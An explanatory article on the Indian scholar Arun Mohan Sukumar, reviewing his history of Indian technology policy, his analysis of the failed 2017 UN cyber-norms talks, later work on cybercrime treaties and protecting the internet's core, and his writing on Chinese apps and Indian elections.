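# Arun Mohan Sukumar on technology, cyber norms and artificial intelligence

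## Who is Arun Mohan Sukumar, and what does his history of Indian technology argue?

Arun Mohan Sukumar is an Indian lawyer, author and scholar of international relations who writes about technology and the state. Much of his academic work concerns cyber norms, which are expectations about how states should behave in cyberspace. Unlike rules of international law, these norms are voluntary and non-binding. He has also written about digital public infrastructure (DPI), shared technical systems for identity, payments or data exchange that public and private services build on, such as India's biometric identity scheme Aadhaar. He wrote *Midnight's Machines*, a history for general readers of how Indian governments since independence in 1947 have handled technology and tried to shape citizens' views of it.

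### Career

Sukumar studied law at NALSAR University of Law in Hyderabad, then earned a master's degree and a doctorate at the Fletcher School of Tufts University, according to his current Ashoka University staff page, *Arun Sukumar*. He was also an assistant editor at The Hindu, a national daily, and a senior fellow at a research centre of National Law University Delhi, according to an earlier staff profile, *Arun Sukumar heads ORF's Cyber Security and Internet Governance Initiative* (2017). He was at the Delhi centre in June 2015 when The Hindu published his column *Stepping up to cyberspace* (2015). In it he urged India to offer the "zero draft", or starting text, of a legal regime for cyberspace. He wanted an international court for cross-border cyber crime and a binding treaty in place of the Tallinn Manual, a set of guidelines on cyber warfare that Western experts had drawn up under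 NATO's auspices.

From 2015 to 2019 he headed the technology programme of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. During those years he also took part in the diplomacy he was writing about. The UN's disarmament research institute invited him to serve as an independent legal expert to the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a series of small groups that negotiated reports on state conduct in cyberspace between 2004 and 2021, though the 2017 round ended without one. He was the non-governmental member of India's delegation to consultations on the Tallinn Manual. In 2017 he joined a group on cyber norms set up by India's National Security Advisor, according to Founding Fuel's *Arun Mohan Sukumar*. He then moved to Leiden University in the Netherlands as a postdoctoral fellow, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Arun Sukumar*, and later became an assistant professor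 there. He is now an assistant professor at Ashoka University in India.

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) has close ties to business and government. The Caravan's *Parent Entity* (2020) says it was founded in the early 1990s under the watch of Dhirubhai Ambani, the founder of Reliance Industries, and describes Reliance as by far its largest donor. ORF's published lists show that Reliance gave about 744 million rupees between April 2016 and December 2019, roughly 80% of the domestic contributions listed. Over the same period, Facebook gave about 32 million, Google about 8 million and Microsoft about 1.5 million, all for projects. India's foreign ministry also paid for projects. The Hewlett Foundation, an American philanthropy, supported ORF's work on cyber policy, and its grant record, *Observer Research Foundation* (2020), lists regional discussions on cyber norms as one purpose.

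The most visible product of the technology programme was CyFy, an annual conference on cyber security and internet governance that ORF first held in 2013. According to the announcement in Digital Watch's *Cyfy 2015* (2015), its purpose was to debate surveillance, free expression and norms of state behaviour with the needs of developing countries in view. About 350 people had attended the 2014 meeting. By 2017 Sukumar was a co-chair, and the *CyFy 2017 agenda* (2017) listed Indian and British ministers on one panel and Facebook's chief security officer on another. Sukumar spoke on internet governance in a session chaired by a Google policy director. The Internet Governance Project thought the choice of speakers showed that India was readier to listen to the West than to promote its own agenda.

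So some of ORF's donors were discussing their own regulation at ORF's conference. This is relevant to what Sukumar wrote about technology companies while at ORF, though the donor lists identify payments only as core or project funding and do not link any to his research.

### The argument of the book

Sukumar's *Midnight's Machines* (2019), which Penguin published while he was a doctoral student, starts from the premise that independent India could make little of the technology it wanted. Every prime minister nonetheless stayed closely involved with the subject, and failure became politically damaging as technical progress began to matter at elections. Sukumar writes that the Indian state responded with political manoeuvres to "amplify its rare successes and obfuscate its many failures" (quoted in Sundar, 2020, *Building India's technological edifice*).

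Governments therefore made a separate effort to shape public opinion, but their messages conflicted. Leaders told citizens to acquire a "scientific temper", Nehru's phrase for a rational habit of mind, but also warned them against becoming slaves to machines. They wanted people to be excited by rocket launches and also to value *jugaad*, making do with what is at hand. Sukumar thinks that Indians learned from this to distrust technology, and that this made it harder for later governments to persuade them to adopt machines that earlier governments had disparaged.

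Sukumar tells the story in four "ages", each roughly matching a period of government. The first, the "Age of Innocence", is that of Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister from 1947 to 1964. This is Sukumar's most revisionist account, because Indians usually remember Nehru as the great patron of science. He grants that Nehru built institutions but argues that Nehru doubted big machines could modernise a society. The book's most serious criticism is that Nehru hesitated to expose Indians to what the historian David Arnold calls "everyday technologies", modern conveniences that make daily life easier.

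His evidence includes the Community Development Scheme of 1952, a programme of rural works and food production that was also meant to accustom villagers to modern techniques. The government judged it a failure. As Shankar Sunil Nair recounts in The Wire's *How Nehru's Politics Hobbled Modern India's Use of Technology for Development*, Sukumar puts much of the blame on Nehru's outlook, and points to how little the scheme spent on tractors and synthetic fertilisers. But India was also short of foreign exchange and restricted its imports, so the government might have bought few tractors whatever Nehru thought of them.

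### The solar cooker

The book's main example from these years is a solar cooker. On 21 March 1952 the Times of India reported that Nehru had eaten vegetables cooked on a device from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a state laboratory in Delhi. The cooker would cost 50 rupees and need no fuel, and private firms were reportedly seeking contracts. Four years later the same newspaper called it an "utter failure". In *The cooker affair*, an extract from the book, Sukumar (2020) describes what happened in between.

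The solar cooker had influential supporters. Rajendra Prasad, later India's first president, had reportedly seen a fellow prisoner demonstrate one in Patna Jail in 1944. He passed a prototype to the NPL and asked Sir Jehangir Ghandy of Tata Steel to help develop it. Shanti Swarup Bhatnagar, who ran the NPL's parent body, the Council of Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), promoted the cooker as a discovery that had caused a "worldwide stir". Foreign newspapers covered it. India gave the design to Egypt, and in 1954 hosted a UN-sponsored symposium on wind and solar energy. The government of Southern Rhodesia ordered four cookers but placed no further orders.

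Sukumar argues that the solar cooker was doomed by its price and by villagers' habits. At fifty rupees, it was too expensive for the rural households it was meant for. Its makers admitted that it was no use just after sunrise, when labourers ate before leaving for the fields. Cooking on it was also hard work for a meagre result. Sukumar mocks the NPL's scientists for letting the aluminium reflectors gather dust and lose their shine to imitate village conditions. This is his weakest point, since a dirty reflector seems a fair test of how the cooker would perform in a village. Thousands of cookers were reportedly sold, but he found very little evidence that anyone in rural India used them. The historian D.D. Kosambi, who favoured solar energy, said that only the contractor had made money, by selling the parts for scrap.

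*The poor woman's energy* (2023), an academic history of solar technology, confirms the basic facts, including Nehru's meal and the invitation to host the conference. But it calls him "a keen solar booster", which fits badly with the reluctant Nehru of Sukumar's larger argument. A cheap stove for village kitchens is clearly an everyday technology, and Sukumar himself allows that the project could be seen as an attempt to bring modern amenities to new citizens. On this evidence, Nehru's government wanted such technologies for ordinary people but was bad at making them.

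The episode doesn't show whether the state was deceiving anyone, either. Sukumar writes that it is unclear whether Bhatnagar and his colleagues were inflating India's prowess or truly believed the cooker could be produced at scale. That is a fair reading of the record, but a history of political "machinations" needs some cases in which the people in charge knew their claims were false.

The failure's later effects are even harder to measure. Sukumar calls it a pivotal moment that hurt the prospects of homegrown technology, and cites one account that it set back applied science by at least a decade. A colleague recalled that K.S. Krishnan, the NPL's director, withdrew from anything technological. In 1963 the government commissioned the British physicist Patrick Blackett to review the laboratory. But Blackett identified older and wider problems: scientists leaving for foreign universities,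 an unsettled balance between pure and applied research, and weak links with industry. A survey in the late 1960s found that more than half of CSIR's scientists wanted to leave their jobs and go abroad, but those problems would explain this even if the cooker had not failed.

Some evidence suggests a lasting effect on the public. In Founding Fuel's *Why Indian technology projects haven't made global impact* (2020), N. Dayasindhu describes his father, then in his eighties, scoffing at a state government's advertisement for solar power. When asked whether the cooker was the reason, his father agreed and called it one of the best con jobs independent India had seen. This is one man's memory, but it shows the kind of distrust Sukumar has in mind.

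### Computers, from threat to promise

The "Age of Doubt" runs from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, and Indira Gandhi was prime minister for most of it. Defeat by China in 1962 had exposed how poorly equipped India's forces were, and attention moved to electronics and defence. The state became the regulator, producer and largest customer of technology. *India's Technological History through the Looking Glass* (Kanaujia, 2020) reports Sukumar's view that this arrangement put technology out of ordinary people's reach. The government preached "appropriate technology", meaning cheap, small-scale devices suited to villages, and tightened controls on imports. Yet it was also spending heavily on a nuclear programme that had produced no electricity in its first two decades. Nair thinks Sukumar brings out this double standard well.

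The book's clearest example of a government reversing itself is India's policy on computers. The country's leading scientists had understood the importance of computers in the 1950s, but India failed to build a computer industry. In the 1970s, Sukumar argues, the state hid this failure by denouncing computers as costly machines that destroyed jobs. In the 1980s it asked people to welcome them and met fierce resistance.

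The argument depends on the government's motive for attacking computers. A government that sincerely feared for jobs in a poor country with plenty of labour would have made much the same speeches as one covering up an industrial failure. To show that the attack was a pretext, one would want private admissions from officials that the real trouble was India's inability to make computers. Sukumar himself sees more than cynicism in leaders' wish to temper how Indians saw technology. When Happymon Jacob interviewed him for The Wire, he gave philosophical and moral reasons for it as well as political ones.

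The material on the 1980s is much richer. A long passage of the book, which Scroll.in published as *India built a visionary nationwide computer network*, follows Narasimhiah Seshagiri, the scientist in charge of the National Informatics Centre. In 1982 his team linked the seventeen venues of the Asian Games in Delhi to a control centre that displayed results instantly. Rajiv Gandhi, who was responsible for the Games, noticed their work. When Gandhi became prime minister in 1984, Seshagiri had a draft computer policy ready. The government adopted it with minor changes, and the price of personal computers fell steeply.

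Seshagiri then proposed NICNET, a network to carry government data between Delhi, the states and the districts, at an estimated cost of 2.4 billion rupees over three years. Opposition to computerisation was growing, and the finance minister, V.P. Singh, advised him to build the network first and ask the cabinet afterwards. NICNET opened in 1987 with a master earth station in Delhi and regional hubs, whose Japanese computers exchanged data by satellite with PCs in state and district offices. By 1989 it reached nearly every district. Officials anywhere on the network could search for records held elsewhere in the country.

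The agriculture ministry used NICNET to track reservoir levels and issue flood warnings, the passport office in Delhi used it to computerise applications, and from 1991 courts could use it to look up cases and precedents. Sukumar thinks the greater change was in bureaucrats' attitudes. They had believed for decades that computers were "evil" and "inappropriate" for India, and NICNET changed their minds by making their work easier. He also finds that ministers gave better answers in parliament after 1990, largely because they had the data.

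These bureaucrats support his thesis well because they had absorbed the state's old line against computers and gave it up only after using the machines. The other opponents in the passage fit it less well. Left-wing intellectuals and senior scientists complained of "screwdriver technology", meaning that Indians would merely assemble imported parts, and of American firms hiring Indian programmers as cheap labour. They were worried about dependence on foreigners, and would have been even if the government had never warned that computers threatened jobs.

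Sukumar blames command and control for the fact that all this data produced no Indian computing revolution and no Indian Google. A small circle around the prime minister made the decisions without consulting the states, while regional politics was gaining strength. The states were reluctant to share data and agreed only when the central government promised to pay the full cost.

This is a convincing account of friction inside government, but it does less to explain why computers did not reach the public. Sukumar draws a comparison with California, where Apple sold a machine that children used in classrooms. NICNET was built for officials. A better bargain with the states would have given India a fuller government database, but it would still have been closed to most citizens. Patchy dial-up access and the lack of fast connections, both of which he mentions in passing, probably mattered more.

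The ages also overlap somewhat. The Asian Games system dates from 1982, when Indira Gandhi was still prime minister, so the turn towards computers had begun under the government that Sukumar associates with doubt.

### Modi and the digital state

The "Age of Rediscovery" follows the market reforms of the 1990s and covers the boom in software services, Aadhaar and Narendra Modi, prime minister since 2014. Sukumar traces the thinking behind Make in India, Modi's manufacturing campaign, to Madan Mohan Malaviya, a nationalist leader of Mohandas Gandhi's time who believed that India's future lay in industry. Sukumar concludes that leaders from Nehru to Modi tried to modernise India on their own terms and "with little success".

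Reviewers found this the thinnest part. Nair complains that Sukumar attends more to Modi's rhetoric than to results, and that his treatment of Aadhaar and its architect, the software billionaire Nandan Nilekani, is less incisive than the earlier chapters. Kanaujia would have liked an assessment of Make in India's first five years. Both have a point, because elsewhere Sukumar compares promises with outcomes, as he did with the cooker, and Aadhaar had plenty of outcomes to examine. Nair mentions starvation deaths where the identity system depended on an inadequate electricity grid. The Caravan's *The Bangalore Ideology* (2023) later described such platforms as often forced on citizens, a point that would have sharpened Sukumar's theme of state persuasion.

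Sukumar himself was hopeful at the time. In the month the book came out, he gave a TED talk, *The future of human-machine symbiosis* (2019), on how smart machines had changed the way Indians work, study and date, and could help marginalized people.

### The reviews

The book won the Ramnath Goenka award for non-fiction, and the politician and author Shashi Tharoor, in *My Choice of Best of 2019 Books*, predicted that readers would come to regard it as the definitive account. Dayasindhu praised it for covering politics and technology together, where others write separate histories of people or institutions. He also had quibbles about omissions. One of these, a real gap in a book about public trust, was India's electronic voting machines, a home-grown technology that a partly illiterate electorate came to accept.

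The most searching criticism came from Aasim Khan (2020), in *A Mechanical History of India*, who admired the archival work but thought the book failed to provoke deeper debate about causality and power. He is largely right about causality. The cooker, the tractors and the missing computer revolution all have rival explanations that Sukumar mentions or could have mentioned, but he seldom weighs them against his own. The criticism about power is weaker. The NICNET story is about who could give orders to whom, and why a prime minister with some 400 seats in parliament could not make the states cooperate. Sukumar also observes in the cooker chapter that the country's most distinguished scientists were government secretaries who reported directly to Nehru, which made it impossible to judge the laboratories apart from politics.

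But the power described here is among ministers, officials and scientists, and Nair objects that hardly anyone else appears in the book. Sukumar says little about trade unions or the upper-caste character of the technical institutes, and ordinary people appear mainly through surveys. The two extracts support Nair's objection. They record when farm labourers ate breakfast, but not what any of them said about the cooker. This is a serious limit in a book about the state's influence on public attitudes, because it documents the state's messages far better than how people received them. Nair also thinks that Sukumar equates technology with novelty and so passes over railways, textiles and mining, where most Indians encountered machines.

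Nair's objection that the book leaves private business out of the Nehru years, concluding that Nehru held the private sector at arm's length, is easier to answer. The cooker chapter begins with Ghandy of Tata Steel and ends with a contractor selling scrap. But the book still lacks the account Nair wants of how business and caste were tied to the state.

Kanaujia accuses Sukumar of preferring imported technology to the slow building of Indian capacity. The cooker chapter is partial evidence against this. In it, Sukumar sets out a defence of the project, including that it might have saved imported fuel and would have freed cow dung for use as manure, and he blames its failure on haste. He does not say that India should have bought its stoves abroad. Kanaujia also points out that the book examines none of India's four official science and technology policy statements, a criticism that is harder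 to answer. The 1983 statement, which came between the Asian Games network and Rajiv Gandhi's computer policy, would have been an obvious place to look for when the state changed its position.

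## Why did the UN talks on cyber rules fail in 2017, and what did he think should follow?

In June 2017 the fifth GGE ended without a report. Its members, experts from 25 countries, had to reach consensus, and they disagreed over one paragraph about international law. Sukumar thought they had given up useful agreements over a needless argument.

### What the earlier groups had agreed

In its 2013 report, the GGE stated that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace, and that states must respect human rights there and must not use proxies to commit unlawful acts. In its 2015 report, the group repeated much of this, added the duty not to intervene in other states' affairs, and set out eleven cyber norms. Under one of these norms, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure.

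The 2015 group got round its hardest disagreements with careful wording. Western states wanted to name the right of self-defence, and others refused. As a compromise, the group's report recalled that the UN Charter applies "in its entirety", which includes Article 51 on self-defence. The report also noted four principles of international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, without using that term. It nearly mentioned countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking international law. According to The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, they were left out partly because time ran out.

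The General Assembly then asked the fifth group to study *how* international law applies, so the old compromises were no longer enough.

### The fight over paragraph 34

Draft paragraph 34 brought all three subjects back. Cuba rejected it openly, and Russia and China reportedly did so as well.

On self-defence, Cuba complained that the text equated malicious use of computers with armed attack. Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, two specialists in the law of cyber conflict, answered in *International Cyber Law Politicized* (Just Security, 2017) that very few cyber operations would be grave enough to count as an armed attack. The International Court of Justice had also held that the right of self-defence applies whatever weapon the attacker uses.

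In *The UN GGE Failed. Is International Law in Cyberspace Doomed As Well?*, Sukumar (2017) looked for military motives behind the failure. A state with weaker conventional forces can use cyber operations against a stronger one, but it loses that advantage if the victim is allowed to respond with conventional force. Russia would therefore worry about wording that might help the United States justify such a response. India might welcome the same wording, because it would want that option against Pakistan.

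Cuba said that applying humanitarian law would legitimise war in cyberspace. Schmitt and Vihul thought this confused the rules on how to fight with the rules on whether a state may fight at all. Sukumar suspected that countries with fast-growing offensive programmes were buying time. Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish between military and civilian targets, but a cyber weapon aimed at an army's network may have to cross civilian networks to reach it. A government that doesn't yet know what its weapons will do has a reason to avoid committing to that rule.

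The third dispute concerned a right to "respond to internationally wrongful acts", which everyone understood to mean countermeasures, the standard example being hacking back at a state that has unlawfully hacked you. Opponents pointed out that it is hard to tell who is behind an attack, especially for countries with few technical resources. Schmitt and Vihul replied that a state which hits the wrong target breaks the law itself, even if its mistake was reasonable, so the law already discourages haste. In Sukumar's view, the United States pressed for this right because it had clearly stronger offensive capabilities, while others feared rash responses and rules written by the strongest militaries. He reports that early drafts painstakingly tried to list the situations that would justify countermeasures.

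He offers no documents for these motives, and what he writes about India is conjecture. But The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese officials said privately that they were reluctant to commit while China lagged behind the United States in cyber capabilities. It also says that Russian and Chinese resistance grew out of the American interventions in Serbia and Iraq. A Chinese negotiator remarked in 2015 that the United States does whatever it wants and then calls it self-defence. That suggests a general distrust of American power as well as the narrower military calculations Sukumar describes.

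### Was the controversy "manufactured"?

Sukumar calls the controversy "manufactured" because the two earlier reports had already declared that international law applies, and no country seemed to deny that a state could defend itself against a cyber operation amounting to an armed attack.

Two negotiators confirmed to Sukumar that the group had agreed on several practical matters. It had worked out what it means for a state to "knowingly" let others use its territory for unlawful acts. Members would act against the spread of malicious tools and stop companies from attacking third parties, including those abroad. They had also come close to declaring it unacceptable to attack vital parts of the Domain Name System, the internet's address book. All of this was lost with the report. Sukumar thinks detailed norms do more to guide states than endorsements of legal principle, so he considers it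 a strategic mistake that the major powers used their political capital on paragraph 34.

This programme was more modest than the binding treaty he had called for in The Hindu two years earlier. It is also more persuasive than his description of the dispute as "manufactured", which fits badly with his own account of what each side stood to gain or lose. If the wording could make American retaliation against Russia easier to justify, the two governments had a real disagreement. His evidence supports the narrower claim that they were not really arguing about whether the law applies.

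Schmitt and Vihul agree with Sukumar that the legal questions were easy. They call them "soft-balls" and accuse the objectors of politicising settled law. Sukumar blames both sides, but Schmitt and Vihul blame the states that refused. They also think it matters whether a report affirms the law. They quote an American official who argued that a text that left out lawful responses would neither deter attackers nor reassure other countries that those responses have limits. Sukumar's article has no good answer to the point about reassurance, because a norm against damaging power grids doesn't specify how far the victim may go in return.

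The Cipher Brief blames the demand for detail, arguing that "precision is the enemy of agreement" in such talks and that Western governments should not have asked the GGE to endorse again what the Charter already guaranteed. It also sees little prospect of new norms, because no state was ready to accept new constraints, and quotes a former GGE chair as saying that no more norms were needed. But if the negotiators Sukumar cites were right, the same group had just agreed on some quite precise norms, so precision seems to have prevented agreement mainly where the use of force was involved.

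### What happened next

Sukumar predicted that the failure would push governments to write their own cyber doctrines and seek bilateral or regional deals that would "legalize" cyber norms. He also wanted the discussion to move to a new forum.

His first forecast was good. By 2021, fourteen states, including France, Germany, China and Iran, had declared that sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace, according to Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* (2021). Britain disagreed, and Estonia and France had taken opposite positions on whether one state may carry out countermeasures on another's behalf. The failure of 2017 was not the only reason states declared their positions, since the next GGE's mandate provided for an annex of national statements.

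Regional deals were less successful. According to the same article, the only notable multinational agreement that sovereignty is a rule was a footnote in NATO's cyber doctrine, and Britain reserved its position on it. The most prominent new initiatives brought governments together with companies and campaigners. The Netherlands promoted the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace and France promoted the Paris Call, both with Microsoft's support. These initiatives produced further voluntary norms.

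The General Assembly created two new forums in 2018. Russia, as The Cipher Brief had guessed it might, led the push for an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which any UN member could join. The United States led the effort for a sixth GGE. Both groups reached consensus in 2021.

In *The UN Struggles to Make Progress on Securing Cyberspace*, Basu, Poetranto and Lau (2021) were disappointed with the OEWG's report. They found that after 200 written submissions and 110 hours of statements, the report mostly repeated earlier GGE reports and mentioned neither humanitarian law nor accountability.

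The GGE did better about two months later. Its report named humanitarian law, said it applies only in armed conflict, and stressed that recalling its principles does not legitimise conflict, which dealt with Cuba's objection. The report still didn't use the term self-defence or explicitly mention countermeasures. Just Security judged that the most significant progress on norms was the new commentary on the eleven norms from 2015, including the one about a state's territory.

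This result supports Sukumar's view of where states could agree, and it shows that they had not lost the gains of 2017 for good. But the group also settled one of the three disputes in a few sentences. Affirming a legal principle was evidently more feasible, and less harmful to the work on norms, than he had thought.

A second OEWG ran from 2021 to 2025. Its successor, the Global Mechanism, is a permanent forum open to all states, according to the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026). The Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July, with El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, as chair. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* describes two thematic groups, one on emerging threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping countries protect it.

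*Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), in the Russian daily Kommersant, reported that states concentrated on threats at the plenary. International law shared a single day with two other items. The chair had designated the thematic groups' leaders, but Nicaragua and Venezuela argued that all members should choose them. Delegations also quarrelled over vetoes on outside organisations. In mid-November the chair was still circulating questions to prepare the groups' work. Sukumar has his new forum, and its early work leans towards the practical matters he favoured, but it is too new to show whether it can settle anything.

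### Why cooperation stays informal

By 2024 Sukumar was asking why states kept returning to talks that could not bind them. In *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, Sukumar, Broeders and Kello (2024) call a body informal if it has neither a founding treaty nor a permanent secretariat. Such bodies can produce only non-binding guidelines. The article introduces a journal's special issue and draws on existing scholarship, UN documents and a conceptual map of the institutions. It contains no new interviews or statistical tests.

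Its explanation begins with rivalry between states. Russia began asking the UN for a treaty in 1998, largely to restrain the United States, which did not want to limit its own operations. The compromise was an expert group that would examine "relevant international concepts". Other countries, including India, Brazil and South Africa, avoided taking sides. When the General Assembly voted for both a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), many of them may simply have wanted to avoid offending anyone.

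The second part is companies, which own much of the internet's infrastructure and whose technical standards and terms of use often serve as rules in practice. Insurers in the Lloyd's market, for example, have written their own definitions of state-backed cyber operations to exclude them from cover. Informal talks give companies more room to make proposals than treaty negotiations usually do. But companies don't always prefer informality. Microsoft called for a binding "Digital Geneva Convention" in 2017.

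Neither cause explains why Russia and China, which wanted a treaty, stayed in the GGE. Sukumar and colleagues argue that cyber norms are closer to law than the word "voluntary" suggests. GGE reports since 2013 have put "norms, rules and principles" in one section, and negotiators treat the accumulated texts as settled. Western governments like legal language because they think existing law is sufficient. Russia and China like it because it raises the status of the norms and lets them choose which rules to stress. A former Russian negotiator compared norms to wine, which people judge by the drink and not the bottle.

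This is a plausible account of why the talks continued after 2017, but it weakens Sukumar's earlier argument. In 2017 he treated norms as more worth pursuing than statements about law, but if norms get much of their force from the law they draw on, states had good reason to argue over what that law was.

The evidence that the language of norms and law overlaps is stronger than the evidence that this overlap keeps states in the talks. The article leaves to future research how other institutions came to copy the GGE's approach, and it concedes that the creation of the OEWG is too complex to explain neatly.

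### Does the cybercrime treaty break the pattern?

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime. CSEP's *Centring the Territorial State* (2025), a summary of a Delhi seminar, calls it the first legally binding UN instrument on the subject. Russia had promoted the idea for years. It rejected the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention, although a Russian delegation had taken part in the negotiations, as Lawfare notes.

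Sukumar and Basu (2024), in *Back to the territorial state*, studied what Russia and China asked for. They compared six sets of proposals and drafts from the negotiating committee, dating from 2021 to September 2023. Some recorded each country's edits, so the researchers could trace who had proposed a clause and who had tried to delete it. They also watched recordings of public statements but had no access to the closed consultations.

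They conclude that both countries wanted to reduce Western advantages and give governments more control over data and companies. Russia proposed making it a crime to create software that could destroy, block or copy information in critical systems, which would have covered espionage. China proposed that states should not bypass security measures to collect data held abroad where local law forbids it. Russia also wanted to remove safeguards that let a country refuse legal assistance in political cases, and to delete the article on human rights. China didn't support either deletion, though it resisted limits on how governments could handle data they received.

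This is the best documented of Sukumar's three articles from 2024, because readers can check its claims against the drafts. Its account of motives is less well supported. Russia and China conduct the kinds of operations their proposals would have banned, and Sukumar and Basu suggest that the two countries felt safe because the proposals covered only states and they relied on proxies. But the Russian clause on software would have applied to individuals, and another part of the clause would have punished private companies.

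The two countries also got much less than they wanted. The chair's draft of September 2023 left out several of their proposals. Russia tried to restore them, while China was more selective, perhaps because it has more to lose economically. Only Iran, Belarus, Burkina Faso, Venezuela and Egypt backed the clause on critical systems at that session. Sukumar and Basu write that many developing countries stayed largely silent, yet their table lists Ghana, Kenya, Brazil and the Philippines as opposing weaker safeguards on legal assistance. According to ORF Middle East, Russia protested when negotiators later shortened the treaty's title to one about "cybercrime".

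The treaty is an exception to "pervasive" informality, and Sukumar and Basu acknowledge that it "bucks the trend". The earlier article called the negotiating committee "semi-formal" because it could set its own rules of deliberation, although its product would be binding. That label understates the exception. By the article's own definition, informal bodies can't produce binding rules, and this committee had a mandate to write a treaty.

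Still, the exception does not weaken the thesis much. Cybercrime already had a formal treaty in the Budapest Convention, and police cooperation against criminals constrains a government less than limits on its own spies and soldiers. The proposals that came closest to such limits were among those that failed to win broad support. "Informal" is therefore still a good description of the rules for state conduct, over which the 2017 talks broke down, but a poor one of cyber governance as a whole.

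Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* points out that the treaty provides for judicial settlement of disputes, which might let another state take Russia to the International Court of Justice over cyber operations. If the case succeeded, the treaty would cover state conduct after all. That depends on which states ratify it, and in October 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an advocacy institute in Washington, was urging the United States to press its allies not to ratify. FDD (2025) preferred the Budapest Convention, which had more signatories.

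### Protecting the internet's core

In the third article, *Core concerns*, Broeders and Sukumar (2024) return to a norm that the 2017 group had nearly agreed on. They argue for protecting the "public core" of the internet, meaning the functions that route traffic, assign names and numbers, and secure connections. The core includes cables and exchange points, the protocols that run over them, and the organisations in charge of both.

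Their evidence is a survey of incidents, mostly from the war in Ukraine. Russia has manipulated routing tables to send traffic meant for occupied Ukrainian territory through its own networks. Both sides have exploited basic protocols to flood each other's systems with data. A Russian attack on the Viasat satellite network also affected other European countries. Ukraine asked ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, to revoke Russia's ".ru" domain. ICANN refused, warning of permanent damage to trust in the internet.

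Such damage can easily spread by accident. In 2008 Pakistan ordered its providers to block YouTube, and Pakistan Telecom changed its routing information to comply. Networks around the world copied the change, and YouTube became unreachable outside Pakistan too.

The internet kept working through the war, and Broeders and Sukumar admit that most of the operations caused no serious disturbance. They argue, however, that UN security talks have always dealt with unlikely but grave dangers. Ukraine also had an unusually large number of exchange points and connections to foreign networks, so a less well-connected country might not cope. Above all, they fear that governments will treat these attacks as acceptable if nobody objects.

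Both UN reports of 2021 recognised the need to protect the internet's core, but Broeders and Sukumar think that norms and existing law are still too weak, partly because states haven't settled how sovereignty applies to infrastructure shared worldwide. They want legal limits as well as norms. In 2017 Sukumar had regarded a norm on the Domain Name System as a gain in itself and the quarrel over law as a distraction, but he and Broeders treat the unsettled law as one of the main obstacles. In a later book, *Protecting the Internet's Core*, they consider the harder question of whether states must only refrain from attacking the core or must also stop threats that affect the internet beyond their borders. At the Global Mechanism's plenary in July 2026, several delegations raised the risks to subsea cables, satellites and data centres.

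## How should India deal with the United States, China and the companies that hold its data?

Indians were going online with cheap Chinese phones and using American and Chinese apps, and no public body was tracking how much data the Chinese companies collected. Sukumar took up this problem while he was also writing about UN norms, and Ashoka University lists two book chapters by him from 2021 on India's position. One is "Look West or Look East? India at the Crossroads of Cyberspace". The other, *The Specter of Chinese Interference* (Sukumar and Deo, 2021), examines the danger that Beijing might use Chinese apps to influence Indian elections.

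### Chinese apps and Indian elections

In 2020, after Indian and Chinese troops clashed on their disputed Himalayan border, India banned 224 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat. The government cited reports that apps were secretly sending users' data abroad. Sukumar and Deo set out to explain how China could interfere in an Indian election and why it might want to, though they had no "smoking gun" to show that it had done so or was planning to.

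They argue that China's behaviour had changed. Its propaganda abroad had mostly praised the Communist Party, but in 2019 Twitter and Facebook removed thousands of fake accounts and pages linked to Chinese actors that had tried to stir up conflict over the Hong Kong protests. Circumstantial evidence also connected Beijing to disinformation against Taiwan's president before the 2020 election.

In India, China would have an advantage that Russia lacked in the United States in 2016, because Chinese companies owned some of the platforms. Of the hundred most downloaded apps on India's Google Play store, 18 were Chinese in 2017 and 44 in 2018. TikTok reached more than a third of Indian smartphone users by the end of 2019. Several of the Chinese apps worked in many Indian languages and did well in small towns and villages, where the national media and security agencies paid least attention. The apps'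 owners could also decide what people saw. Sukumar and Deo cite a press report that BIGO Live, a streaming app, asked its moderators to make videos of protests against India's 2019 citizenship law less visible.

They are less convincing on why China would interfere. They suggest that China might inflame religious tensions, and point out that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman followed a fake account impersonating an Omani princess, which had attacked India's treatment of Muslims. Following an account is very weak evidence, and they concede that nothing shows Chinese actors supported or amplified such accounts.

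China might also want to protect its investments in particular Indian states. In 2016, soon after China blocked India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the chief minister of Madhya Pradesh, a member of Modi's party, called for economic cooperation to continue. He had reportedly just offered Chinese investors dedicated industrial parks. But if investment alone wins over local politicians, China has little need to risk a disinformation campaign. The remaining possibility is that China would try to defeat a national leader hostile to it, and the only precedent cited for that is Taiwan.

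They themselves say that most political disinformation in India is produced domestically. Shortly before the 2019 general election, Facebook removed nearly 700 pages and accounts linked to the two main parties. A ban on Chinese apps would not have affected those pages and accounts.

Later evidence supports part of Sukumar and Deo's forecast, that someone would try to exploit ethnic divisions. *Beijing's online influence operations along the India–China border*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes fake accounts that promoted a video about "Little China", the idea that India's north-eastern states belong more naturally with China. One account had 22 followers, at least six of which also looked fake. India's World, which summarised the findings, called the campaign largely ineffective. It is impossible to say whether a campaign on popular Chinese-owned apps would have worked better,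 because India had banned them.

### What each choice would cost

India would accept the risks above if it kept Chinese technology, but if it excluded that technology it would lose cheap handsets, competition in 5G equipment and a source of capital. China had invested at least 8 billion dollars in the country over three years. Sukumar and Deo call the Indian market for news and social media a "two-horse race", so a ban on Chinese platforms would also leave most of that market to American ones.

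They do not recommend a general ban. They want India's Election Commission to bring together state officials, police and intelligence agencies to look for foreign campaigns, especially in Indian languages. They also want India to support the Paris Call, whose principles include preventing foreign interference in elections. Finally, they want Modi to raise the issue with Xi Jinping, because Chinese companies had a lot to lose in India if people saw them as tools of interference.

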